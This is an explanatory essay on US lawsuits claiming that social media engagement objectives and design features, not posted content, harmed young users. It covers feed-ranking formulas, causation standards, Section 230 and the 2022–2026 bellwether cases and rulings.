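# Proving in court that an engagement objective, not content, caused harm

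## What has to be proved, and where the lawsuits stand

Since 2022, thousands of young people, school districts and state governments in the United States have sued the companies behind Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. They allege that the companies designed these products to encourage compulsive use, and that this contributed to depression, anxiety, eating disorders and suicide among the young. The plaintiffs mostly blame the way each product chooses and delivers posts, rather than the particular posts and videos a user saw. They also blame the engagement objective behind those choices, which is the quantity the company was trying to increase, such as minutes watched, return visits, clicks or likes. The same kind of claim can arise over AI chatbots, whose developers train them to increase a score that often comes from users' ratings.

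### How a feed gets its order

A ranking program orders the posts in a feed separately for each user. It starts with a pool of candidate posts and predicts how the user would respond to each one. On Instagram, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, the predictions include how likely the user is to enjoy a post, skip it, or swipe through a whole set of pictures. The signals behind the "enjoy" prediction include likes, comments, reshares and the time a user spends on a post. The program combines the predictions into one number, which Meta calls a "relevance score", and sorts the posts by it. It then adjusts the result, for example by avoiding several posts in a row from the same page and mixing in recommended posts from accounts the user may not follow.

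X, formerly Twitter, went further and released the source code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), from the trade outlet PPC Land. An AI model estimates the probability of each kind of engagement with each post, and X says the final score is a weighted combination of those estimates.

 In the simplest form, which leaves out everything X does to filter posts before and after scoring, the calculation looks like this:

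score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a comment × probability of a comment) + (weight for a long watch × probability of a long watch)

Each probability is an estimate of how one user will respond to one post. The company chooses the weights to reflect its objective, so a company that wants more viewing time raises the weight on long watches. Engagement-based ranking orders posts this way, by how likely the user is to react or keep watching.

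In this invented example, a 14-year-old opens an app that has three posts to show her. The first three columns of numbers give the predicted probabilities, and the last three give each post's score under three different sets of weights.

| Post | Like | Comment | Long watch | Weights 10, 5, 2 | Weights 1, 20, 2 | Weights 1, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **3.45** | 1.50 | 1.40 |
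| Quarrel about school uniforms | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.90 | **4.45** | 2.45 |
| Dieting video | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 1.70 | **6.14** |

She sees her cousin's photo first when likes count most, the quarrel when comments do, and the dieting video when watching does. The posts and the predictions about her stay the same throughout. But the dieting video comes first in the last column only because she would watch it. The weights therefore affect her through the posts they bring up, which causes much of the difficulty in these lawsuits.

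Real weights can be very uneven. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code, a former Facebook data scientist, Jeff Allen, found a file listing them. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as 75. As Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out, the formula also gave a high weight to the chance of negative feedback, such as a user marking a post "not interested", so not every weight rewarded activity. Platforms change their weights often, and Twitter had already updated that file once. A plaintiff who used an app for ten years therefore used it under many different formulas, and she may have to identify the "algorithm" she blames year by year.

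### Objective, feature and content

Third-party content is whatever users post, such as a photo, a quarrel or a dieting video. A design feature is a part of the product that works the same way whatever the post says. Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications are the usual examples. The objective is what the company designed the features and the ranking to increase.

In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering leader at Facebook who later worked as a consultant for Instagram, said that infinite scroll and autoplay were meant to increase time spent, and that the company chose notifications for the rate at which they brought people back. He also recalled that Instagram once told users "you're all caught up" when they reached the end of the new posts, but later put suggested posts underneath so that they could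 keep going. These are one critic's recollections of what the features were for, and they don't establish whether the features hurt anyone.

Features can be removed without changing the posts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a browser extension, Purpose Mode, that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. Participants in their study spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on the sites and said they felt less distracted, according to Scientific American. The study was small, and it removed recommendations together with the other features, so the 21 minutes can't be credited to any one of them. The drop also doesn't show that the features injured anyone, since time on a site is not an injury.

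Ranking is hard to classify under this scheme. It is clearly part of the company's design, but its predictions depend partly on what the post says.

Suppose the 14-year-old watches dieting videos until two in the morning and develops an eating disorder. Her lawyers could blame the videos themselves, the autoplay feature that started the next one before she had decided whether to keep watching, or the company's decision to rank by watch time, which put dieting videos at the top of her feed. All three claims fit the same night's viewing, but they require different evidence and face different legal obstacles.

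### Negligence and failure to warn

Most individual injury claims rest on negligence. A plaintiff has to prove that the company owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm is a kind for which courts award damages. The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, more likely than not. In a design case, a company breaches its duty by building the product in a way that a reasonably careful company would not have, given the risks it knew or should have known about, so much of the argument concerns what employees knew and when.

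In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognise, and that a reasonable company would have warned them. The causal question differs from the one in the design claim, where jurors compare what happened with what would have happened had the company built the app differently. In the warning claim, they imagine the same app with a warning, and the child or a parent must have been likely to act on it. The two claims can therefore have different outcomes in the same case.

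### What counts as a cause

The oldest test is but-for causation, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when there is a single cause but can fail when there are several. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a but-for cause, because the house would have burned without it, yet the fires clearly caused the damage.

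California's courts use the substantial factor test. A company's conduct is a substantial factor if it contributed to the harm in a way that was more than remote or trivial, even if it was not the only cause. This is easier on plaintiffs in one respect, because a girl who was bullied by classmates and used four apps does not have to show that one app was the only cause of her illness. But California's standard jury instructions include an optional sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Outside cases like the two fires, then, plaintiffs usually still face the but-for question, and a defendant can argue that the girl would have become just as ill without any app.

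Lawyers also distinguish general causation, which is whether a thing can cause a type of harm in some population, from specific causation, which is whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. A plaintiff must prove both, and good evidence of one may be weak evidence of the other.

Suppose that 10 in every 100 light users of an app become depressed, against 15 in every 100 heavy users, and that heavy use accounts for the whole difference. That would establish general causation, but 10 of the 15 depressed heavy users would have become depressed anyway. With nothing else known, the chance that heavy use made the difference for any one of them is 5 in 15, or one third, well short of more likely than not. The rate among heavy users would have to pass 20 in 100 before the statistics alone met that standard, which is why some US courts have treated a doubling of risk as a benchmark. This rough calculation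 ignores people whose depression came sooner or was more severe because of the app. It also ignores everything particular to the plaintiff, such as the timing of her symptoms, her medical records, or what happened when her parents took the phone away. Plaintiffs' lawyers need that particular evidence because population studies seldom settle an individual case.

Before the second Los Angeles trial, the defendants objected to one jury hearing two plaintiffs' cases. They argued that differences in the plaintiffs' social media use, mental health histories and alleged injuries could confuse jurors. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the objection, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* (2026).

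### Section 230

Even a plaintiff who can prove all this may lose if her claim amounts to blaming the company for what other people posted. The obstacle is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Its central sentence provides that no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of "any information provided by ...". A website that hosts a reader's libellous letter is therefore generally not liable for the libel, although a newspaper that prints the same letter can be. The person who wrote the letter is still liable.

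The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". So a company has no protection for material it wrote itself, and it may lose protection for material it helped to develop. The protection also applies only to claims that treat the company as a publisher or speaker. Plaintiffs therefore argue that building autoplay, or choosing to maximise watch time, is the company's own conduct and a different act from publishing a video. Legal scholars disagree about whether this argument works. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska told Scientific American that case law does distinguish content from design, though the line is unsettled, while Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University called the distinction "illusory".

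Section 230 also provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under state laws inconsistent with it. Read alone, the first half could mean that a company cannot be sued at all, and the companies did argue for that immunity. In August 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Section 230 is a defence against liability and that the companies had appealed too early, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*. The cases go on, and the companies can raise the defence again.

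### The cases so far

The lawsuits are mainly in two large groups. The California state cases are in a coordinated proceeding, known as the JCCP, before Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles, which had nearly 3,000 cases by September 2026. The federal cases are in a multidistrict litigation, or MDL, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. In summer 2026, the MDL had about 1,400 school district cases, 1,000 personal injury cases and 29 cases by state attorneys general, according to K-12 Dive, an education news outlet. Published totals vary. Scientific American reported more than 10,000 individual cases nationwide in its article on the March verdict.

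No court could try so many cases one by one in a reasonable time, so the judges begin with bellwethers, test cases whose results help both sides decide what the rest are worth. In the MDL, lawyers for both sides proposed candidates and the court narrowed the list. A bellwether verdict does not bind the other plaintiffs.

The bellwether cases have so far led to many settlements but set very little precedent. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in the first case, brought by a young woman known as K.G.M. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The next plaintiff,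 R.K.C., settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment. Meta settled with one teenager days before the second trial and with the other after jury selection had begun, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) recounts. Snap, the last remaining defendant, had settled with both by 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the risk that it will go badly, so these settlements are poor evidence for or against causation.

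State governments have sued under consumer protection laws, which do not require proof that a particular child fell ill. New Mexico won a jury verdict against Meta in March, and in August a judge added to the jury's penalty, bringing the total to $942 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). A separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, from October, concerns data privacy and hate speech. Four of the 29 states in the MDL took Meta to trial in August before an advisory jury, with the final ruling left to the judge (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). That trial ended in its second week with a settlement covering nearly every state. The payment is up to $17 billion according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026),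 and up to $18 billion according to ABC News. Reports also conflict on whether the judge has approved the settlement. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that she approved it the same day, but two weeks later the Daily Journal described it as still awaiting her approval.

| Date | Court | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2022 | MDL | Filing date of the federal proceeding | Daily Journal |
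| 24 October 2022 | JCCP | Filing date of the California proceeding | Daily Journal |
| 24 March 2026 | New Mexico | Jury finds Meta liable; penalty of $375 million | Scientific American; ABC News |
| 25 March 2026 | JCCP | Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent; $6 million for K.G.M. | Scientific American |
| May 2026 | MDL | First school district, in Breathitt County, Kentucky, settles for a reported $27 million | K-12 Dive |
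| Early August 2026 | New Mexico | Judge orders Meta to pay a further $567 million | ABC News |
| 10 August 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Panel dismisses the companies' Section 230 appeals | Axios |
| 18–26 August 2026 | MDL | States' trial against Meta opens and ends in settlement | California Attorney General |
| 28 October–2 November 2026 | JCCP | Second trial begins; Meta and Snap settle | Claims Journal; Reuters |
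| 8 February 2027 | MDL | Scheduled trial of the Tucson and Charleston school district cases | K-12 Dive |
| 16 March and 6 August 2027 | JCCP | Scheduled dates for the next individual trials | Daily Journal |

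## Three accounts of what caused the harm

The 14-year-old in the earlier example watched dieting videos until two in the morning and developed an eating disorder. Her lawyers would say the company built an app she could not stop using. The company would say that if anything on the app hurt her, it was the dieting videos, which other people made. A sceptic would ask how she was eating, sleeping and getting on at home before she first opened the app.

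Some people give more than one of these accounts. Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara law professor, thinks that the law cannot separate an app's design from its posts and that trauma may explain many of the plaintiffs' illnesses.

### The plaintiffs' chain

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarizes the federal plaintiffs' allegation as being that the companies designed their platforms "to maximize screen time, which can encourage addictive behavior in adolescents". The California plaintiffs' lawyers go into more detail in Panish Shea Boyle Ravipudi's *Master Complaint (Personal Injury)* (2024), whose allegations individual plaintiffs can adopt as their own. They allege that the companies wanted children in particular, because children have more free time, see more advertisements and grow into adult users. To keep them, the lawyers argue, the companies borrowed techniques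 from slot machines and the cigarette industry. The lawyers allege that features including endless feeds, rewards that arrive unpredictably, trophies for heavy use and incessant notifications caused injuries ranging from anxiety and eating disorders to suicide.

The argument has four links.

| Link | What the plaintiffs allege | What they need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The company chose to maximise young people's use | What the company measured and rewarded in the years when the plaintiff used the app |
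| Feature | That choice produced endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and the like | That the company built or kept the feature to raise use, and could have built a safer one |
| Compulsive use | The features left some young users unable to stop | That the plaintiff lost control of her use, and would have kept more control without the features |
| Injury | Compulsive use made them ill, whatever they watched | A route from use to illness that does not depend on particular posts |

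The law does not require a plaintiff to prove the engagement objective. In a negligence case the jury decides whether the company was careless, and a company can carelessly build a harmful feature for convenience or to copy a rival. Evidence of the objective helps to prove carelessness, because a company that set out to increase children's viewing time was at least thinking about how long they watched. It also gives jurors a motive for the company's conduct. But because a plaintiff can win without it, a verdict in her favour does not by itself establish that the engagement objective caused her harm.

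Wanting people to keep using a product is also common. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who points out that video games keep people playing and that novels and television series use cliffhangers. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at Nebraska, thinks social media goes well beyond this. In comments to Scientific American, he compared it to a slot machine that knows a player's favourite games, buzzes in his pocket when his friends start playing, and spins again unless he opts out. A novelist, by comparison, writes the same cliffhanger for everyone and can't tell which reader is about to stop reading.

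The plaintiffs then have to connect the objective to particular features. Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineering leader who said that infinite scroll and autoplay were meant to increase time spent, also told Scientific American that such features had no meaningful safety review and that internal processes "whittled down" the features that would have protected users. If he is right, his account is evidence of carelessness as well as of purpose. Weak age checks and poor parental controls, which are also on the lawyers' list, fit the chain less well because they don't make anybody scroll. They let more children in or keep parents from stopping them, so they do harm only if something else in the app is harmful.

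Compulsive use involves a loss of control, so a teenager who spends three hours a day on YouTube because she enjoys it is not using it compulsively. Meta's researchers made a similar distinction in a March 2020 report, which the master complaint cites. They called use "problematic" when a person very often or always felt guilty about it or unable to control it, and when it also hurt that person's sleep, productivity, parenting or relationships just as often. Such a definition identifies who has a problem but not what caused it, so the plaintiff still has to show that the platform's features, and not just loneliness or boredom, kept her using it.

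The plaintiffs keep content out of their claim by linking illness to compulsive use itself, and lost sleep is the clearest example. A girl who scrolls until two in the morning is tired the next day whether she watched dieting videos or football. The plaintiffs' lawyers also argue that scrolling displaces play and sport. Eating disorders and body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance, are the hardest injuries to explain this way. The plaintiffs can point to beauty filters and like counts, which the companies created themselves, but what the pictures showed surely matters too.

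A weaker version of the claim, which avoids this difficulty, is that the posts did the damage but the feature kept her watching them. Before the K.G.M. trial, Judge Kuhl wrote that a company may still be liable for a feature that "impelled a user to continue to consume content that proved harmful" (quoted in Batt, 2026, *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*). After the trial, according to The American Bazaar (2026), she found substantial evidence for the stronger version, that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content". The weaker version is more plausible medically but harder to defend in law, because the harm comes through material that other people posted.

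A long chain is also hard to prove. Suppose a juror thinks each of the four links is 80% likely and treats them as independent. The probability of the whole chain is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, which falls short of "more likely than not". Removing the objective leaves three links and raises the probability to about 51%. Real links are not independent, since one document about late-night notifications might support several of them, and judges do not ask jurors to multiply. But the calculation gives plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to include the objective in their opening statement and leave it out of what they must prove.

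Scholars have tried to better justify the separation between design and content. *The platform is the product*, an article on the California law blog SCOCAblog, treats an app's features as the product and the posts as its output. Each user sees different posts, but the notification system, the endless feed and the recommendation code are the same for everyone. Similarly, a hammer is a product whether its owner uses it to build a house or hang a picture. This is a good reason to regard the features as something the company made and can be held responsible for. It is less useful for proving causation, since the same code can send one girl dieting videos and another football videos, and perhaps only one of them falls ill.

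### The companies' answer: no posts, no harm

*Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), an article on the technology blog Techdirt, argues that infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications have no effect without posts that people want to see. If every post on Instagram were a video of paint drying, the article argues, the app would still have all these features, but nobody would become addicted or sue. The article is otherwise harshly critical of Meta.

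Meta has said much the same in court. After losing the K.G.M. trial, it argued that the evidence repeatedly tied the plaintiff's troubles to the content she viewed, not to autoplay or infinite scroll (NY Daily Record, 2026). It also argued that she was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Meta was not admitting that she had an addiction, because a judge asked to enter judgment against a verdict takes the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won.

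The paint-drying feed shows that the posts were necessary for the harm, but the features may also have been necessary, since one illness can have two but-for causes. Similarly, nobody would get hooked on a slot machine that never paid out, yet few people would blame gambling problems on the coins and not the machine.

In this invented example, each of four groups of 1,000 girls uses a different version of an app. The table shows how many girls in each group develop an eating disorder because of the app.

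| Posts | Feed that ends, no autoplay | Endless feed with autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Paint drying | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary posts | 2 | 8 |

Eight girls fell ill using the app with ordinary posts and an endless feed. Removing the features would have prevented six of those cases, and replacing the posts would have prevented all eight. These numbers add up to more than eight because six of the girls fell ill only from the combination of features and posts, so the harm can't be divided into a share from design and a share from content. The counts also don't determine who should pay. Instagram's users supply its posts, whereas a casino supplies its own payouts, and Congress wrote Section 230 to make that difference matter.

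Goldman (2026) argues in *Comments on the Jury Verdict* that a social media service consists of third-party content, and that its configuration is a publisher's decision about how to present that content. A newspaper editor who puts a murder on the front page and the gardening column on page 30 is publishing, even if her motive is to sell papers. In Goldman's view, a company that puts one video after another is also publishing, even if the arrangement is called "design". Meta (2025) made this argument in its lawsuit against California's restrictions on personalised feeds for teenagers. It described its feeds as edited compilations of other people's expression and relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

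Goldman's argument is more convincing for some features than for others. Choosing which video comes next looks like an editor's work. Sending a notification at midnight or starting the next video automatically looks less like it. A company could stop doing either and still offer every post in the same order. The argument covers ranking best, and ranking is also where an engagement objective has its most direct effect.

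### Turning a content claim into a design claim

Goldman's other objection is practical. If plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by complaining about design, he told Scientific American, "they will always do so", and the statute will protect nobody. Claims about content are easy to recast as claims about design. A father who would once have sued because a site showed his daughter a dieting video can sue over the same events and the same injury because the site ranks by watch time, has an endless feed and does not check her age.

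Small sites, like large companies, make design choices. Search engines rank results, email providers filter spam, and a forum that lists the newest message first has chosen an order, as Techdirt points out. A small forum for people with a chronic illness may email members when somebody replies to them, and a lawyer could call that a feature that increases engagement. Much of Section 230's practical value comes from ending weak cases early, before the cost of exchanging documents and going to trial. A small site that loses this protection may have to settle a case it would have won.

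Techdirt also warns that design claims will bring back a penalty that online services faced before 1996 for making editorial choices. A court had held that Prodigy, an online service that moderated its message boards, was a publisher and could be liable for whatever its moderators missed, so a service that moderated nothing was safer. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove this penalty. Techdirt's example is from the New Mexico case against Meta, in which the state treated the company's 2023 decision to encrypt Messenger as a harmful design choice because encryption also hides the messages of people who abuse children.

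*What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, takes the logic further. Almost everything an AI system does reflects some design decision, whether about its training, instructions, memory or interface. If a plaintiff need only show that an output resulted from design, the distinction between what a company says and what it does "could lose all meaning". Companies would probably respond by recommending less and removing lawful but controversial material.

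R Street would still allow design claims. It accepts the Ninth Circuit's decision to let a lawsuit proceed over a Snapchat filter that printed the user's speed on a photo and, the plaintiffs said, encouraged dangerous driving. That danger did not depend on what the photo showed. R Street would require every plaintiff to name the specific design decision she objects to, show that its danger was foreseeable and that the company could reasonably have guarded against it, and prove that the company's failure to do so injured her. A claim against an endless feed might meet these requirements. R Street is much warier of claims about recommendations and ranking, since these decide which information reaches people. A claim against the engagement objective would therefore have more trouble, because so much of the objective's effect comes through ranking.

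Dickinson responds, also in Scientific American, that Congress meant Section 230 to spare online services the crushing work of policing what users post. A claim that a company should not have built a particular feature would not require that work. This argument is fair for autoplay but weaker for ranking, because a company might well have to look at the posts to know whether its ranking was safe.

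In the MDL, the companies use inseparability as an argument about causation, under the name "entanglement". They say that the school districts cannot separate the harm done by features open to challenge from the harm done by posts and by features that Section 230 protects. The districts' lawyers reply, in Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), that content will be in the background of any claim against a social media company, and that juries routinely sort out overlapping causes. They add that a school district has not viewed any content, which is true but a weak argument, because its pupils have.

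The re-pleading objection is strongest early in a case, when the judge has only the complaint and a lawyer can describe almost anything as design. At trial, the plaintiff has to prove that the feature injured her, and R Street itself thinks causation "should be a major limit" on these claims.

### The sceptics' answer: something else explains it

Someone who thinks Section 230 is irrelevant can still doubt that the apps made the plaintiffs ill. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* draws on a newsletter by Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, and Katelyn Jetelina, who runs a newsletter on epidemiology. They describe substantial correlational evidence of harm and "some, but not much, causal evidence". Studies that randomly assigned people to stop using social media had mixed results, which depended on how long people stopped,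 whether they quit entirely and what they had used it for. Nesi and Jetelina think social media is highly unlikely to give an average, healthy teenager a mental illness. Correlation alone is weak support for the plaintiffs because depression may cause the phone use, as when a depressed girl who cannot sleep reaches for her phone.

Nesi would keep the word "addiction" for the few people who cannot stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives. She thinks this helps the case against the platforms, because calling everybody addicted shifts attention from the design of the product to the diagnosis of the user.

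A small average effect is compatible with severe harm to a few. Rossini (2026), in *Big tech has defeated everything for 30 years*, reports that the researcher Amy Orben found small average associations between social media use and lower wellbeing, but cautioned that these might hide severe harm to some young users, particularly girls aged 12 to 15. If 95 teenagers in 100 lose nothing and five lose ten points on a wellbeing scale, the average loss is half a point. The average is the same if all 100 lose half a point each, which none of them would notice. The average alone can't distinguish these cases. This weakens the sceptics' general argument but strengthens their case against an individual plaintiff, who now has to show that she is among the few who were severely harmed.

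Costa Rica ranks fourth in the 2026 World Happiness Report, although its people use social media as much as Americans do. Techdirt also argues that if infinite scroll and autoplay were the main problem, Costa Rica would be suffering too. I find this unpersuasive as evidence about illness.

 

The newsletter acknowledges that Costa Rica does not necessarily have less mental illness. A strong social life could also protect people from a feature that is dangerous to those who lack one.

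The doubts about individual plaintiffs are more damaging. Techdirt's earlier article argues that an investigator can trace a car crash to failed brakes, but nobody can say which post or evening of scrolling gave a girl body dysmorphia. There are usually other explanations, too. Goldman thinks it "highly likely" that most or all of the plaintiffs have sources of trauma in their lives. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which Calvert quotes, adds that early abuse makes mental illness more likely, that parents can soften the effect of social media, and that most children who use it have no severe problems. Before the first verdict, a Meta spokesperson said in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Trial Sparks Reckoning for Product Design* (2026) that the plaintiff had faced serious difficulties "well before she ever used social media". Meta has since maintained that teenage mental health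 "cannot be linked to a single app", ABC News reported.

One reply is that the law does not require a single cause. In a question-and-answer article from American University (2026), the respondent said that a product need only be a major contributing factor, and that this "neutralizes" the defence that teenage mental health is complicated. This standard answers the argument that other causes existed, but a claim in California can still fail if the plaintiff would have become just as ill without the app.

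The fact that a plaintiff had a traumatic childhood decides very little, because much depends on what the trauma did. Abuse in early childhood might have made a girl ill by itself, in which case the app is not to blame. It might instead have left her less able to put the phone down, or more easily hurt by what she found there. US courts generally hold a careless defendant responsible for harming a vulnerable person, even if a less vulnerable person would have escaped injury. The school districts' lawyers make a similar point about struggling schools when they write that vulnerability "does not excuse misconduct; it magnifies its consequences". Abuse might also have led her to use the app for comfort, and according to Goldman there was some evidence that social media helped K.G.M. to cope.

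### Where the accounts part

Some years ago Nesi studied adolescents in hospital with suicidal thoughts. Many had histories of abuse, neglect, bullying or poverty, and some used social media in ordinary ways. A few, though, had feeds that showed them an endless supply of posts about suicide. For those patients, she writes in a newsletter quoted by Techdirt, it would be very hard to argue that social media did not contribute. Their troubles began outside social media, other users wrote the posts, and a ranking system kept showing them the posts. All three accounts therefore apply to these patients, but they differ on four questions.

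The Ninth Circuit let some 2,400 lawsuits proceed in August 2026 without deciding whether the law can separate the design of a feed from the posts in it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

To separate these causes, a researcher would have to keep the posts the same, change the ranking or the feed, and see whether people's health changed. A court's answer may well differ from the scientific one. A court can allow a design claim even if the posts were also a but-for cause of the harm. It can also reject a claim about ranking as an attack on publishing, even if an experiment has clearly shown that the ranking does harm.

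Commentators disagree about what the companies' documents prove. Rossini mentions exchanges in which Meta employees compared the platform's effects to pushing drugs and to gambling, and she regards the company's internal research as evidence that it could foresee the harm. Techdirt sees employees debating risks in good faith, and fears that companies will stop writing such things down. An employee's worry can show what a company was aiming at and what it knew, but it is much less clear whether it can also show that the feared injury happened.

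Even if a court accepts the design claim, the experiments find harm, and the documents are as bad as the plaintiffs say, the jury must still decide what made a particular person ill. To decide why a 14-year-old stopped eating, for example, it has her medical records, her phone's log of late-night use, and her family's memories of the year before she started using the app.

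## How courts separate design from content

Before anyone weighs medical records or phone logs, a judge has to decide whether Section 230 bars the claim. The judge usually decides this from the complaint alone, assuming that everything in it is true. California courts begin their analysis with a case about a car crash.

### The speed filter

Two boys died in May 2017 when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Minutes earlier, one of them had used Snapchat's speed filter, which printed a user's speed over a photo or video. Many users suspected that Snapchat would reward a picture taken at 100 miles an hour or more. The boys' parents sued Snap for negligent design, alleging that the company knew users suspected this. The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2021 in *Lemmon v. Snap*.

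Under the Ninth Circuit's three-part test, Section 230 protects a defendant if (1) it is an online service, (2) the plaintiff's claim treats it as a publisher or speaker of information, and (3) somebody else provided that information. Snap was plainly an online service. To decide whether the parents were treating it as a publisher, the court looked at the duty they said Snap had broken, which was to design a reasonably safe product. Manufacturers have that duty, but publishers generally don't. Snap could have met it by removing the filter, without altering any user's posts.

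Design was easier to separate from content in *Lemmon* than in the cases over social media addiction. Snap made the speed filter itself, and the danger arose while the boys were driving, before anyone posted anything. The endless feeds in the addiction cases show material that other people posted.

The companies emphasize this difference, but it does not automatically win the case for them. In *Lemmon*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Snapchat would not exist without its users' posts, which makes publishing them a but-for cause of nearly everything Snap does, but it still let the parents sue. Similarly, a cyclist hit by a newspaper's delivery van is not suing over anything printed in the newspaper, even though the van would not have been on the road without newspapers to deliver. Whether Section 230 applies depends on the duty the company allegedly broke, not on whether a post appears somewhere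 in the chain of causes.

The Ninth Circuit had already applied this rule in a case where a website's content was much closer to the harm. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that men had used a modelling website to lure her to a fake audition, where she was assaulted. She said the company knew of the scheme from an outside source and failed to warn its users. The court let her sue because the company could have warned users without removing or investigating any post.

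A 2019 case, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, had the opposite outcome. A man bought heroin from someone he met through a website and died. His mother blamed the site's algorithm, which had recommended a discussion group to him, and its notifications, which told him when somebody posted there. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim because the algorithm and notifications were tools for passing on what other users had written.

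A feed ranked for engagement resembles the speed filter because the company builds it, but it also resembles the site in *Dyroff* because it works by passing on other people's posts. The two judges in charge of the social media cases have treated such feeds differently.

### Los Angeles: harm from the feature itself

In 2023 the companies filed a demurrer, asking Judge Kuhl to dismiss the California cases on the ground that the plaintiffs would have no legal claim even if all their allegations were true. She dismissed the product liability claims in *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2023). In such claims, jurors ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the benefits of its design outweighed the risks. Kuhl thought neither test suited an app that changes with each user. A grandmother might open it to see pictures of her grandchildren,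 a business to find customers, and a child to watch videos of puppies.

Kuhl let the negligence claim go ahead, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed information. The engagement objective matters more in negligence than in product liability, because a negligence case is about what the company did and could foresee, while the two product liability tests leave out what the maker intended. Kuhl described the alleged wrong as a course of conduct, carried out through algorithms, to maximise the time minors spent on the platforms. She noted that the plaintiffs alleged the companies had intended the effect on children's use, not merely foreseen it.

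Kuhl then applied *Lemmon*. The plaintiffs alleged that continuous scrolling and autoplay made it hard to stop, and that notifications at night deprived children of sleep. They also blamed photo filters and rewards such as Snapchat's "streaks", which count the consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged messages. Kuhl held that Section 230 did not bar a claim that these features addicted and harmed children regardless of which posts they saw. Such a claim did not require a company to publish or remove anything.

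The companies replied that the features engage people only through users' posts. Kuhl treated this as a factual dispute. She wrote that a jury might well find that the posts had addicted the plaintiffs, but the complaint could be read as alleging that the design had done so, and at that stage she had to accept that allegation. The companies also objected that the plaintiffs were like a teenager who sues every high school she ever attended without saying which one hurt her, or how. Kuhl left that objection for later, since the plaintiffs had alleged that each platform they used had harmed them.

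California procedure helped the plaintiffs too. A judge cannot use a demurrer to remove part of a claim, so one valid theory of negligence was enough to save the whole claim. The complaint also blamed eating disorders on "thinspiration", posts that promote extreme thinness. Kuhl acknowledged that this allegation could be read as an attempt to hold the companies liable for what others had posted, but she left it in.

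The companies then filed a motion to strike, which allows a judge to remove particular allegations. Most of the injuries at issue this time involved sexual exploitation by adults. One case concerned "challenge" videos, which encourage viewers to do dangerous things such as choking themselves until they pass out. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024), Judge Kuhl struck the allegations that the companies had failed to remove images of child sexual abuse or to provide good ways of reporting them. She reasoned that deciding what to take down is part of publishing.

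Kuhl also struck the allegations that the companies had recommended challenge videos. Earlier that year, in *Wozniak v. YouTube*, a case about scam videos, a California appeals court had held that Section 230 protects recommendations of other people's content. Kuhl called the reasoning of judges who had taken the opposite view "persuasive" but said *Wozniak* bound her.

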